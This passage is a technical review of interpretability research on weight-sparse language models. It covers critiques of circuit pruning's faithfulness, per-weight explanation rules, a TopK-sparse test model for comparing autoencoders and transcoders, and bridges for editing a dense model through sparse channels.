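| Matching a pronoun to a name | `when leo ran to the beach,` | `he` | `she` |
| Identifying the indirect object | `when rita was at the house, alex hugged` | `her` | `him` |
| Ending a sentence | `why do you want that key` | `?` | `.` |

The names in the first task are ten of the most common in the stories, five male and five female. The second task is a simpler version of the one Wang and colleagues studied.

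Drori mostly reproduced the main result of Gao and colleagues. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges and did not match the models' numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison is looser than the original. It supports the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but not the 16-fold figure.

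The circuits also looked interpretable. In the punctuation circuit, one value channel is positive on question words, including "why", "are", "do" and "can", and negative on pronouns. The head attends more to earlier tokens, so the earlier word counts for more. The signal is therefore positive for "do you" and negative for "you do", so the circuit can use word order to recognize a question. Drori suspected that this explanation was incomplete because the head's preference for early tokens was only approximate.

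The explanation is sensible, but it is based on activations from the pruned model. Drori found four reasons to doubt that the original model works the same way.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, the correct word after `when leo went to the woods,` was `is`. Ordinary stories would not teach a model this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, which means it typically gave the "correct" word a probability above 0.95.

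The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori was somewhat reassured that the nonsense task needed more, but worried that so few nodes could solve it at all. The model presumably did represent the gender of a name, so pruning only had to find a route from that signal to two arbitrary words. Freezing thousands of other nodes gave it many ways to do so.

This result gives a baseline for judging circuits. A 10-node circuit is some evidence that the model has a real mechanism for pronouns, because the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes. A 30-node circuit for a comparable task would be much weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues report no nonsense tasks, so their 20 circuits lack this baseline.

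Drori had expected trouble because earlier studies had found that similar masking could give good performance on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. One commenter compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, under which large random networks contain small subnetworks that can learn a task well. The commenter argued that finding something useful in a random network is little evidence about whether a trained network has real structure. Drori replied that lottery ticket subnetworks are still trained, whereas the masked networks in the vision studies are not, and the commenter conceded the point.

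### An attention pattern that disappears

In the full model, the head that handles the pronoun task attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit uses the same head without its query or key channels, so the head attends equally to every token.

The circuit still works because its value channels respond strongly to names and very weakly to everything else. Averaging them over the sentence gives a small signal that comes almost entirely from the name. If `when leo ran to the beach,` is seven tokens long, the name gets a seventh of the attention, so the output is about a seventh of what full attention on the name would give. The output still has the right sign, and later steps can enlarge it. Drori concludes that the circuit lacks a crucial part of what the original model does.

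A circuit with equal attention can still be faithful. In the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, a head also averages over the whole text, which led to the correct prediction that long lists would confuse the full model. The pronoun circuit similarly implies that the name's influence fades as the sentence gets longer, but the full model can avoid this by attending to the name.

### Nodes that change their meaning

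Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning.

| Circuit | Node | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1651, layer 0 | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| Indirect object | 244, layer 1 attention output | shows the first name's gender at the last token | does not depend on the first name at the last token |
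| Punctuation | 1455, layer 1 MLP output | negative on questions, near zero otherwise | does not show whether the sentence is a question |

Node 1651 is the mildest case. It separates male from female names both before and after pruning, and a constant shift could explain the change in its activations. For example, if the original values were 1 for male names and 0 for female names, and pruning removed an input that added 1 at every name, the new values would be 0 and −1. Later nodes would still receive the same information, but a description of the node based on its pruned activations would be wrong.

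The mismatch at the other two nodes is harder to dismiss. In the circuit, each node carries the information that determines the answer, but in the original model, neither carries that information at the token where the circuit uses it. A reader of the circuit would conclude that node 1455 detects questions, but it doesn't do so in the original model, which OpenAI's method is supposed to explain.

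This matters most for labels based on a pruned circuit. Gao and colleagues checked some of their nodes across the pretraining text, and at least the string circuit's output channel kept its meaning there.

### Circuits that learn the wrong rule

The strongest evidence comes from the indirect-object task. Every prompt Drori used for pruning contained one male and one female name, so two rules gave the same answers.

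- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

Only the first rule gives the right answer when both names have the same gender. For `when leo went to the shop, alex hugged`, the correct answer is `him`, but the second rule gives `her`.

Drori studied the model with 3,072 channels, which was right on 89% of the prompts with different genders and 81% of those with the same gender. The second rule would always fail on same-gender prompts, so the full model can't be using that rule alone. Its slightly lower accuracy on those prompts is consistent with a mixture of the two rules in which the first dominates.

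Drori pruned this model 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target task loss. Many of the 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they captured only the second rule. Others behaved quite differently, even though all the runs started from the same model with the same settings. A researcher who ran the search once could have reached either explanation.

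Including same-gender prompts in the task would have ruled out the second rule, but only because Drori thought of it in advance. Gao and colleagues face the same problem with the 20 tasks they wrote by hand. They call their circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent" because they use one mask for every prompt in a task. But the mask only has to work for those prompts, so the circuit can still fail on other kinds of prompt.

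### How normalization hides missing nodes

Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the normalization layers then enlarge whatever remains, so a small circuit can look complete.

Suppose ten nodes in the full model each write 0.3 to a channel that raises the right token's score, for a total of 3. The stream's root-mean-square size is 1, so normalization leaves the value at 3. If the unembedding multiplies the channel by 1 for the right token and −1 for the wrong one, the scores differ by 6, and the right token gets a probability of 0.998. Now suppose pruning keeps one of the ten nodes, and the stream's size falls to 0.1. The channel holds 0.3, but dividing by 0.1 gives 3 again, so the circuit gives the same probability as the full model with a tenth of the original value in the channel. If the stream's size had stayed at 1, the probability would be 0.65.

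To remove this loophole, Drori ran the original model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers its normalization layers divided by, and used them in the pruned model. This made the circuits much larger, but Drori considers it the right way to prune.

However, this method didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, its circuits did better than those from ordinary pruning in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024, which surprised Drori. The search settings might explain the difference. Drori tuned them once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice would have affected every run.

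### Zero or average

Drori froze nodes at zero instead of at their averages because this usually gave much smaller circuits. But if a node's activation is always close to 3, it acts as a constant that later nodes depend on. Freezing the node at its average preserves that constant, while freezing it at zero removes it. Freezing nodes at zero may also shrink the residual stream more, which would make the normalization layers scale it up more.

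Drori's use of zeros weakens the case against the original circuits, which Gao and colleagues found with averages, though it isn't clear by how much. Drori thought in hindsight that averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. But a commenter who had run similar experiments generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, the opposite of Drori's result. The commenter described the evidence on changed nodes and attention patterns as very clear.

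This disagreement is part of a wider problem. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identified six ways in which ablation experiments vary and tested them on three published circuits. The faithfulness scores depended heavily on these details, and two of the circuits, including the one from GPT-2 small, did much worse under a more precise method. The paper concluded that the correct circuit depends on what replaces the missing nodes as well as on the set of prompts.

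More broadly, Drori argues that researchers shouldn't aim only for smaller circuits at a given loss. Switching to zeros improved that measure but may have made the explanations worse.

### Stricter ablations

A commenter whose group breaks trained weights into simpler components had seen similar problems in that work and suggested a remedy. Ordinary pruning freezes every node outside the circuit at once, so the search can choose a set of nodes whose combined removal happens to give the right answer because the errors cancel.

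Suppose the right token's lead over the wrong one is the sum of three contributions: P adds 1, Q adds 4 and R subtracts 3, so the full model's lead is 2. If the circuit contains only P, freezing both Q and R at zero leaves a lead of 1. The answer is still right, so Q and R look irrelevant. Freezing Q alone, however, gives a lead of 1 − 3 = −2, and the answer is wrong.

The remedy is to freeze only some of the outside nodes, either at random or in the most damaging combination. The second version amounts to finding a circuit C that minimizes

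max over S of L(C, S) + λ · (size of C),

where S is any set of nodes outside the circuit, L(C, S) is the task loss with only the nodes in S frozen, and λ is the price of each node. Ordinary pruning considers only the case in which S contains every outside node. An adversary finds the worst S by gradient ascent, using masks much like those that find the circuit.

This should also close the normalization loophole without saved scales, because the adversary can leave enough outside nodes running to keep the residual stream near its normal size. If the adversary could choose a different S for each prompt, it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit, so the commenter's group makes it choose one S for a whole batch.

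Drori suggested a similar direction but hadn't found a satisfactory measure of faithfulness. In one attempt, Drori ranked the original model's nodes by how much removing each one raised the task loss, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits did poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning, and Drori suspected that they only kept activations in their normal range, much like a constant. Full causal scrubbing might also be too strict, because it would penalize a circuit for leaving out such nodes.

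Drori recommended choosing a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. Stricter pruning would probably enlarge the circuits in both kinds of model, but the ratio between their sizes might shrink or grow, so sparse models may not keep their advantage.

### Which claims survive

Drori concludes that the results show the pruning algorithm is flawed but provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising, which is a narrower conclusion than the post's title suggests. The results also come from small two-layer models and new tasks. Drori did not test OpenAI's circuits, so nobody has shown that any of those is unfaithful. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gao and colleagues kept the claim that they validated their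 circuits "with considerable rigor". As of October 2026, there appears to be no published reply to Drori.

The claim least affected is that a sparse model has few connections, which follows from how it is trained and doesn't depend on pruning. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the OpenAI team calls this certainty the method's big advantage. Drori expected the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues to be more faithful than pruned circuits, because the pruning of those graphs doesn't directly optimize the final prediction. But the graphs can be unfaithful for a different reason, since they depend on cross-layer transcoders, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers used a toy model with a known circuit and found that transcoders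 could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. Every edge in a weight-sparse circuit is one of the model's own weights, though pruning can still change what passes through it.

The explanation of the bracket circuit also holds up fairly well, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes that the unpruned model then made. A circuit that existed only after pruning would be unlikely to predict them. Checks on ordinary code give the string circuit some support. One showed, for example, that a constant can replace most of what its query does. The explanation of how the model tracks a variable's type has no comparable test, so the doubts about pruning fully apply to it.

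The 16-fold difference in circuit size shows only that a search needs fewer edges to solve a task in the sparse model. It doesn't yet show that the sparse model's own computation is 16 times simpler, because some of the circuits found in either model could be accidental. Testing this would require stricter ablations in both models. Another option is to skip pruning and explain single weights over the full range of training text, as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* does.

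## Explaining single weights, and using sparse models to test other methods

Pruning shows only what a weight does on one task's prompts, and the same weight may do something else in ordinary text. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), researchers looked, one weight at a time, for the places in general text where each weight matters. They chose no task in advance and left the rest of the model running. The full paper, from July 2026, has a different title and contains the scores for the inputs of the two quote neurons.

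Gao and colleagues found that even randomly selected nodes seemed somewhat interpretable. This was part of the reason for hoping that circuits could be traced without task data, which would also require explaining a good share of the edges.

### From a weight to a rule

The procedure for one weight goes as follows.

1. Set the weight to zero and run the model on a large body of text. At every token, measure how far the predictions move from those of the intact model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
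2. Keep the tokens where the predictions moved most, enough of them to account for 90% of the total change.
3. Show these tokens in context to a large language model, which writes a short Python function meant to return true where the weight matters. The function can look up to eight tokens to either side. By default, collect 100 candidate functions for each weight.
4. Run the model twice more for each candidate, first with the weight restored only where the function returns true, then with it restored only where the function returns false.
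5. Score the candidates, keep the best one, and score it again on text that the language model has not seen.

The scores compare four losses: L_full for the intact model, L_none with the weight removed everywhere, L_rule with the weight restored where the rule holds, and L_not with the weight restored everywhere else.

- recovery: r = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)
- inverse: v = 1 − (L_not − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)
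- score: s = min(r, 1 − v)

A perfect rule has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. The researchers count a weight as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75, which means a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. The rule must also hold at no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that was true almost everywhere would restore the weight almost everywhere and score well without explaining anything. A rule that picked a random fraction p of the tokens would have a recovery of about p and an inverse of about 1 − p, so under this limit it would score at most about 0.5.

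One weight in OpenAI's sparse model connects residual channel 690 to neuron 1203 in MLP layer 6. The best rule for this weight returns true when the current token is `import` or `from`, the two keywords that Python uses to load other code. Removing the weight changes the average loss by 0.00042 nats per token. The model's loss on the test code is 2.34, so if the change is an increase, the loss without the weight is 2.34042. Restoring the weight only at the two keywords brings the loss back to 2.34, for a recovery of 1. Restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss at 2.34042, for an inverse of 0, and the score is 1. The change looks small because it is averaged over all tokens. If one token in a hundred were `import` or `from`, the loss would rise by 0.042 at those tokens, which would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 4%.

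The two measures overlap more than is obvious from their formulas. If removing a weight at one token changed only the prediction at that token, all of the loss would belong either to the rule's tokens or to the others, and r + v would equal 1. The sum can differ from 1 only when attention carries the effect to later tokens. In the published examples the sum stays close to 1, with pairs such as 0.79 and 0.19, or 0.27 and 0.73, so a high recovery usually means a low inverse.

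Recovery can also be above 1. A weight that responds to the word "as" in one of Drori's models has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. It apparently helps at the tokens its rule picks out and does slight harm elsewhere, so the model does better when it keeps the weight only at those tokens than when it keeps it everywhere.

### How many weights have a reliable rule

The researchers applied the procedure to samples of weights from two sparse and two dense models. One dense model was Pythia-70m, a small member of a public family of language models. They tested it on text streamed from The Pile, its training data. They tested OpenAI's model on CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code, because OpenAI's training data is not public.

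A rule can pass one check by luck, especially when it is the best of 100 candidates. The researchers therefore scored each rule on ten separate portions of unseen text and measured reliability, the share of the variance in scores that came from real differences between weights rather than from the choice of text. Reliability was around 85% to 90% for the sparse models but only 47% for Pythia. The strictest count includes a weight only if its score on unseen text passes the threshold and is also confidently above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

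| Model | Weights | Test text | Share of sampled weights with a robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | sparse | simple English stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | dense | simple English stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | dense | general text | 0.4% |

The study's abstracts give higher figures. The conference abstract reports 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones, after a single check on unseen text. Repeating the check cut the best sparse rate by more than half and the best dense rate by about five-sixths, so the ratio between them grew. The full paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither the single-check nor the repeated-check rates.

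The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Across four rule-writing models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of weights that passed varied by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger models found rules for more weights. The four tested models ranked in the same order whichever model wrote the rules, and changing the pass threshold or the number of candidate rules didn't affect that order. The ranking is therefore much better established than any particular percentage, and a future language model might raise the 15%.

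The dense models are imperfect controls because they differ from the sparse models in more than sparsity. The study's figure of about 98% zeros fits the sparse model with 1,024 residual channels, which is eight times as wide as the dense one but has only about a third as many nonzero weights. The full paper also describes Drori's sparse model as having a dense output head, but Drori's own post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, does not mention one. Unless the study used other models that the post does not describe, this claim is probably a mistake.

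Each weight tends to matter less in a model with more nonzero weights. Across the four models, removing a single weight changed the loss by between about 0.001 and less than 0.000001 nats, and measurements below about 0.00001 were mostly noise. Weights with larger effects were more likely to have a good rule, and the sparse models had more of these weights. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models could therefore arise because the method can't measure most dense weights well enough to explain them. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the rules for larger-effect weights in dense models also did worse on unseen text.

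The choice of test code is another weakness. OpenAI's model had a loss of 2.34 on CodeParrot, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, and the researchers took the lower loss on CodeParrot as evidence that it was close enough to the training data. But the models on OpenAI's chart of loss and circuit size had losses of about 0.9 to 1.3 on their own kind of code. Although the settings differ, a gap this large suggests that CodeParrot contains a lot that the model never learned to predict. Lin and colleagues had the same difficulty when they built their viewer, so they simplified the code first.

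### What the rules reveal about neurons

Most rules are simple. The most common ones check whether the current token belongs to a short list or is, for example, a digit. A smaller number also check the token next to it, for example whether the previous word ends in "-ed". For each model, at least half of the rules are at most four lines long, and the rules for sparse models are about as long as those for dense models.

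A neuron's weights can show detail that its activation doesn't. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect digits. The rules divide its nine nonzero input weights into groups for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, with others for digits in general.

A neuron in Drori's sparse model is strongly positive on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered", and strongly negative on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero input weights, far more than the average of 16 that a neuron would have in a model with 1,024 channels and 1 in 64 weights nonzero. The researchers examined the 20 weights with the largest effects.

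- Six raise the activation on verbs of speech.
- Three lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed".
- One lowers it on "would" and "could".
- Seven respond to commas and full stops.
- Three respond to particular words or phrases, including "as".

Describing the neuron as a detector of speech verbs would miss the weights that separate "said" from "thought". But some of these groupings are based on weak rules. The weight for "would" and "could" scores only 0.27, but the researchers included it because its rule fits with those of its neighbours. The other 66 inputs had effects too small to measure.

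### What single-weight rules leave unexplained

A rule describes when a weight matters without explaining what it computes. The rule for the weight at `import` and `from`, for example, does not show whether that weight switches neuron 1203 on or off, or which next tokens this makes more likely. Finding out would require following the neuron's outgoing weights through later layers, and each of those weights needs its own explanation.

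The rules also use only the text of nearby tokens, so they can't test whether a phrase refers to a person or whether the code is inside a list that opened 30 tokens earlier. Weights that depend on such things count as uninterpretable, so the rates are a lower limit on how many weights have an explanation.

Removing one weight at a time can also miss weights that duplicate each other, because removing either one changes almost nothing. Restoring weights one at a time does avoid a problem with pruning, where the search can pick a set of frozen nodes whose errors happen to cancel.

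Most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation only if the zeros count as explained. In a model where 98.4% of weights are zero, that share would count as explained even if nobody could interpret any of the remaining weights. Of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled, 85% or more had no robust rule. At the average rate for OpenAI's model, only about 6 of the 41 edges around the string circuit's main parts would have a robust rule, although some of that circuit's most important weights scored close to 1.

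### A language model whose active parts are known

Researchers can at least test a rule for a single weight by restoring the weight. Other interpretability methods are harder to check because nobody knows the right answer. A sparse autoencoder may find a direction that looks like a concept, but the model may not use that direction for anything. Researchers often test such methods on toy models whose features they designed, but those models don't process ordinary language. In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina proposed an intermediate option, a small language model whose MLP layers have a known set of active parts.

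This model has sparse activations, but its weights are dense, so every neuron can read from and write to all 256 residual channels. An MLP layer computes

y = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each neuron has one row of V_in, the input pattern it responds to, and one column of V_out, the vector it adds to the residual stream. The layer's output is therefore always a sum of at most K known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

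Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 such models, each with five pairs of layers, on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories. The models had between 256 and 16,384 neurons per layer. They kept 8, 16, 32 or 64 of them active at each token or, as a dense control, had no limit. The final loss L roughly followed

L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015,

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. By this formula, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 costs no capability if the layers become about 2.3 times as wide. Very wide layers had their own cost, because with 16,384 neurons and only 8 active, 23% of the neurons were dead.

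For the rest of the work, they used a model with 8,192 neurons per layer, 8 of them active at each token. To test whether its neurons could be interpreted, they asked GPT-4o-mini to describe each of 100 random neurons from the examples that activated it most strongly, then to use the description to sort 20 new examples into active and inactive. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense model with the same width, and 50% for guessing.

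They also looked for the neurons behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, it kept 95% of that probability, and with only those 11 removed, it kept 20%. Setting a neuron that represents hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

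Across 16 prompts, the typical circuit had 12 neurons. The model has about 41,000 neurons, but at most 40 are active at each token, or a few hundred over a short prompt, so a circuit of 12 is less remarkable than the model's size suggests. These counts are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because each circuit covers only one prompt and the attention layers keep running.

Some of these circuits show the weakness that Drori found in pruning. For a prompt ending in "looked in the", three neurons were enough to keep 96% of the probability of "mirror". But removing those three from the full model still left 91% of it, so the model can also produce the word without them. Korznikov and colleagues read this as redundancy.

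### Testing autoencoders against transcoders

Korznikov and colleagues used their model to compare two popular methods on the middle MLP layer. The sparse autoencoder worked from the layer's output alone, while the transcoder had to predict that output from the layer's input. Both had a dictionary of 8,192 entries with 8 active at a time, exactly like the real layer, so either could in principle recover the neurons' true output vectors. For each true vector, the researchers found the most similar one in the dictionary and averaged the similarities:

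(1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(u_i, r_j),

where u_i is the true vector of neuron i, r_j is a learned vector, N is the number of neurons, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way.

The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder averaged 0.465. The transcoder also rebuilt the layer's output with about a quarter of the autoencoder's error. It did better in every variation tested, including other numbers of active entries and two other versions of the TopK rule.

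This result is surprising because the autoencoder's task looks easier. It receives the output it has to rebuild, while the transcoder has to learn which inputs activate each neuron. A likely reason is that many sets of directions can rebuild the same outputs. If two neurons nearly always fire together, an autoencoder can store the sum of their vectors as one entry instead of two, with little loss of accuracy. A transcoder that did the same would make mistakes whenever the input activated only one of them.

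Neither method came close to recovering the neurons exactly. A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and 0.465 is about 62 degrees. The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of roughly 0.24, so both methods found real structure. But even the better one usually learned a vector well away from the true one, and it had the right dictionary size and number of active entries, which nobody knows in practice.

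The comparison may favour transcoders, because the layer they imitate has nearly the same form as a transcoder. The variations only partly address this, since they all still imitate a layer with sparse activations. The result also covers only one layer at a time, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that cross-layer transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with one-step shortcuts. Testing whether this happens with a language model would require knowing the true connections between its layers. The new model has known neurons, but its connections are dense. A weight-sparse model would show which connections exist, though the meaning of its nodes is less certain.

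### Watching neurons become polysemantic

The second use of the model is to test the idea that polysemantic neurons come from squeezing many features into too few neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle layer, which has 8,192. Its normalized mean squared error was about 8%, so it is a good but inexact copy.

When an original neuron fires, about 20 neurons in the copy account for 80% of the resulting activity there. About 150 original neurons account for 80% of a copied neuron's activity. One copied neuron combines four unrelated original neurons, including one that leads to words for body parts and another that leads to expressions of time.

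The average of about 160 original neurons per copied neuron mostly follows from the average of about 20 copied neurons per original, since there are eight times as many original neurons. The 20 is more informative, because if each feature were spread evenly, 80% of the activity would cover about 820 neurons. Original neurons that often fire together also tended to end up on the same copied neurons.

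The copied neurons' weights reflect this mixing. For each copied neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the original neurons that contribute to it, counting larger contributors more. The cosine similarity between this average and the copied neuron's real weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. This supports the superposition account for features that a model learned from real text, whereas Elhage and colleagues used invented features in their toy networks. But the copy learned only to imitate a sparse layer, which already had separate features. The experiment assumes, without testing, the hypothesis's claim that an ordinary dense model has such features underneath.

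## Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Nearly all language models in use are dense, and a circuit in a sparse model explains only that sparse model. Gao and colleagues therefore tried using a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which are learned maps that convert activations between the two models. With good enough bridges, a researcher could find a unit with a clear meaning in the sparse model, change its activation, and make the corresponding change in the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this for two units. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they still described the results as preliminary.

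### The encoder and the decoder

A bridge comes before each attention layer and each MLP layer, so a model with 4 pairs of layers has 8 bridges, each with two parts.

- The encoder multiplies the dense model's residual stream by a matrix and then zeroes all but the largest entries with AbsTopK. Its output is an estimate of the sparse model's residual stream at the same point.
- The decoder multiplies the sparse model's residual stream by another matrix to estimate the dense model's stream. It has no nonlinear step.

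Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are the sparse model's residual channels. An ordinary autoencoder learns its dictionary at one point in the model, and the analyst must then work out how entries at one point affect entries at the next. A bridge's entries are channels in a working network, so the network's few nonzero weights already show how they connect. But those weights belong to the sparse model, so they describe the dense model only as far as the bridges make the two correspond.

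### The training objective

Training starts from a finished dense model and adjusts the sparse model and the bridges. Let d_i and s_i be the dense and sparse residual streams just before layer i, where attention and MLP layers count separately. Let f_i be the encoder and g_i the decoder at that point. D_i(x) is the prediction that results from putting x into the dense model at layer i and running its remaining layers, and S_i(x) is the same for the sparse model. The dense model's ordinary prediction is y. The objective has four terms:

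- the pretraining loss of the sparse model on its own
- the reconstruction error, Σ_i [NMSE(f_i(d_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), d_i)]
- the dense-to-sparse error, Σ_i KL(y, S_i(f_i(d_i)))
- the sparse-to-dense error, Σ_i KL(y, D_i(g_i(s_i)))

The pretraining loss makes the sparse model a language model in its own right. The reconstruction error measures how well each model's activations predict the other's. NMSE, or normalized mean squared error, is usually the squared error divided by the squared size of the target. If the target is (3, 4) and the estimate is (3, 3), the squared error is 1, the squared size is 25, and the NMSE is 0.04.

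The last two terms come from hybrid passes, which start in one model and finish in the other. In a dense-to-sparse pass, the dense model processes the text up to layer i, the encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. A sparse-to-dense pass goes the other way, using the decoder. Training compares the prediction from each pass with that of the dense model alone. If the dense model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the hybrid gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.23 nats.

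A bridge with low reconstruction error could still lose information the model needs. Suppose the type of opening quotation mark accounts for 0.1% of the squared size of the dense model's stream at some token. An encoder that dropped it could still have an error of only 0.001, but the sparse layers after the switch could no longer predict the right closing quote. The KL terms would penalize this heavily.

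The KL terms alone wouldn't be enough either. The sparse layers could learn to give the right predictions from converted activations while processing the sparse model's own activations differently. The sparse model's circuits would then reveal little about the dense model. The reconstruction term discourages this by training the converted activations to match the sparse model's own.

### Why each pass switches only once

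Ideally, any mixture of the two models would work, with each layer taken from either model and a bridge wherever the source changes. L layers allow 2^L combinations, which is 256 for 4 pairs of layers (L = 8) and 65,536 for 8 pairs (L = 16), far too many to train on directly. Of the 256, two use a single model throughout, 14 switch exactly once, and 240 switch more than once.

Gao and colleagues train only on passes with one switch, which they describe as a first-order approximation to training on all the combinations. If each switch adds a small error and the errors don't reinforce each other, making every switch accurate by itself would also make passes with several switches accurate.

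The errors from different switches might reinforce each other. For small changes in the predictions, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If two switches each cause a divergence of 0.01, together they cause about 0.02 if their errors are unrelated, but about 0.04 if both errors push the predictions in the same direction. The gap widens with every further switch.

The natural way to test whether one sparse layer does the same job as its dense counterpart is to run the dense model up to that layer, substitute the sparse layer, and then return to the dense model. That pass switches between the models twice, so none of the training terms covers it, and Gao and colleagues report no results for it. They also don't report the reconstruction errors or KL divergences that their bridges reached, so it's hard to judge how closely the two models match overall.

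Even passes that switch models only once add a lot of computation. With 8 layers, a dense-to-sparse pass from every switch point means running 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 sparse layers, in addition to the 8 in an ordinary pass. The sparse-to-dense passes add another 36 dense layers. The added computation grows with the square of the depth, unless each batch uses only a few switch points.

### Editing the dense model through a sparse channel

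To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one feature in the dense model by way of a single channel in the sparse model.

1. Prune the sparse model to find its circuit for a task, then choose a node from the circuit by hand. Removing the node should hurt performance on the task, and its activations should seem to represent a feature of interest.
2. Run the sparse model on two prompts that differ in that feature. At each token t, subtract the node's activation on the prompt to be edited from its activation on the other prompt. Call the difference Δ_t.
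3. Take the row w of the decoder's matrix that belongs to this channel. It contains one number for each residual channel of the dense model.
4. Multiply w by a scaling factor ρ, explained below.
5. Add α · ρ · Δ_t · w to the dense model's activations at each token. The steering strength α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the whole difference.

Because the decoder is linear, changing one sparse channel by Δ_t changes the decoder's output by exactly Δ_t · w, whatever the values of the other channels. The edit therefore moves the dense model's activations along the single direction w.

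The scaling factor is needed because the bridges convert the residual stream before normalization, whereas the edit applies to what the next layer reads after normalization. If W is the decoder's matrix and r_d and r_s are the typical sizes of the two streams, then d ≈ Ws before normalization. Dividing both sides by r_d gives

d / r_d ≈ (r_s / r_d) · W · (s / r_s),

so ρ = r_s / r_d. Gao and colleagues estimate the ratio of the sizes by averaging over a reference dataset.

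As an invented example, suppose a sparse channel is 1 at an opening double quote and −1 at an opening single quote. To make a double-quoted string look single-quoted, Δ is −2 at the opening quote and 0 at the other tokens. If the dense stream is four times as large as the sparse one, ρ is 0.25. If w is (0.8, −0.4, 2.0) in a dense model with only three channels, the full edit adds (−0.4, 0.2, −1.0) at the opening quote. A steering strength of 0.5 halves these values.

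### The two experiments

Both experiments edited the same dense model, which had 4 pairs of layers, but each used a different bridged sparse model. The sparse model for the quote task also had 4 pairs.

| | Quote type | Line ending |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt given to the dense model | a double-quoted string | code ending in `return True` |
| Role of the sparse channel | distinguishes double from single quotes | strongly negative on lines starting with `if`, `while` or `except` |
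| Layer that reads the edited activations | final attention layer | final MLP layer |
| Direction of the edit | toward a single-quoted string | toward `while True` |
| Effect on the dense model | steep rise in the probability of a single quote | smaller rise in the probability of a colon |

In the quote task, the sparse model's circuit resembled the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues had traced in a larger model. The channel in the other task marks lines that should end in a colon. The published chart's caption reverses the direction of the second edit, but the text and the chart's axis agree with the table.

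Gao and colleagues say that both results are consistent with "at least partially successful editing". They plot probability against steering strength but don't report success rates over many prompts. The probability scale is logarithmic, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 looks as large as one from 0.1 to 1, although the smaller rise would barely change what the model writes. The charts also include a "random" baseline, which the paper doesn't define. It might be a random edit of the same size, which would be a useful control, or just the probability expected by chance.

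The result on line endings may be weaker because the edit changes only what the next layer reads, not the residual stream itself. In the quote task, information about the opening quote can reach the last token only through attention. If the final attention layer does most of this copying, editing what it reads can change the answer. By the time the final MLP layer reads the end of the line, earlier layers may already have written to the stream in favour of a newline. Their output goes straight to the final scores, and the edit can't remove it.

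The dense model might also use several directions to represent how a line should end, with the sparse channel matching only one. Or the second set of bridges might be less accurate than the first. Gao and colleagues describe the result as a partial edit of the dense model's representation but don't test why it was partial.

### Shared representations and shared mechanisms

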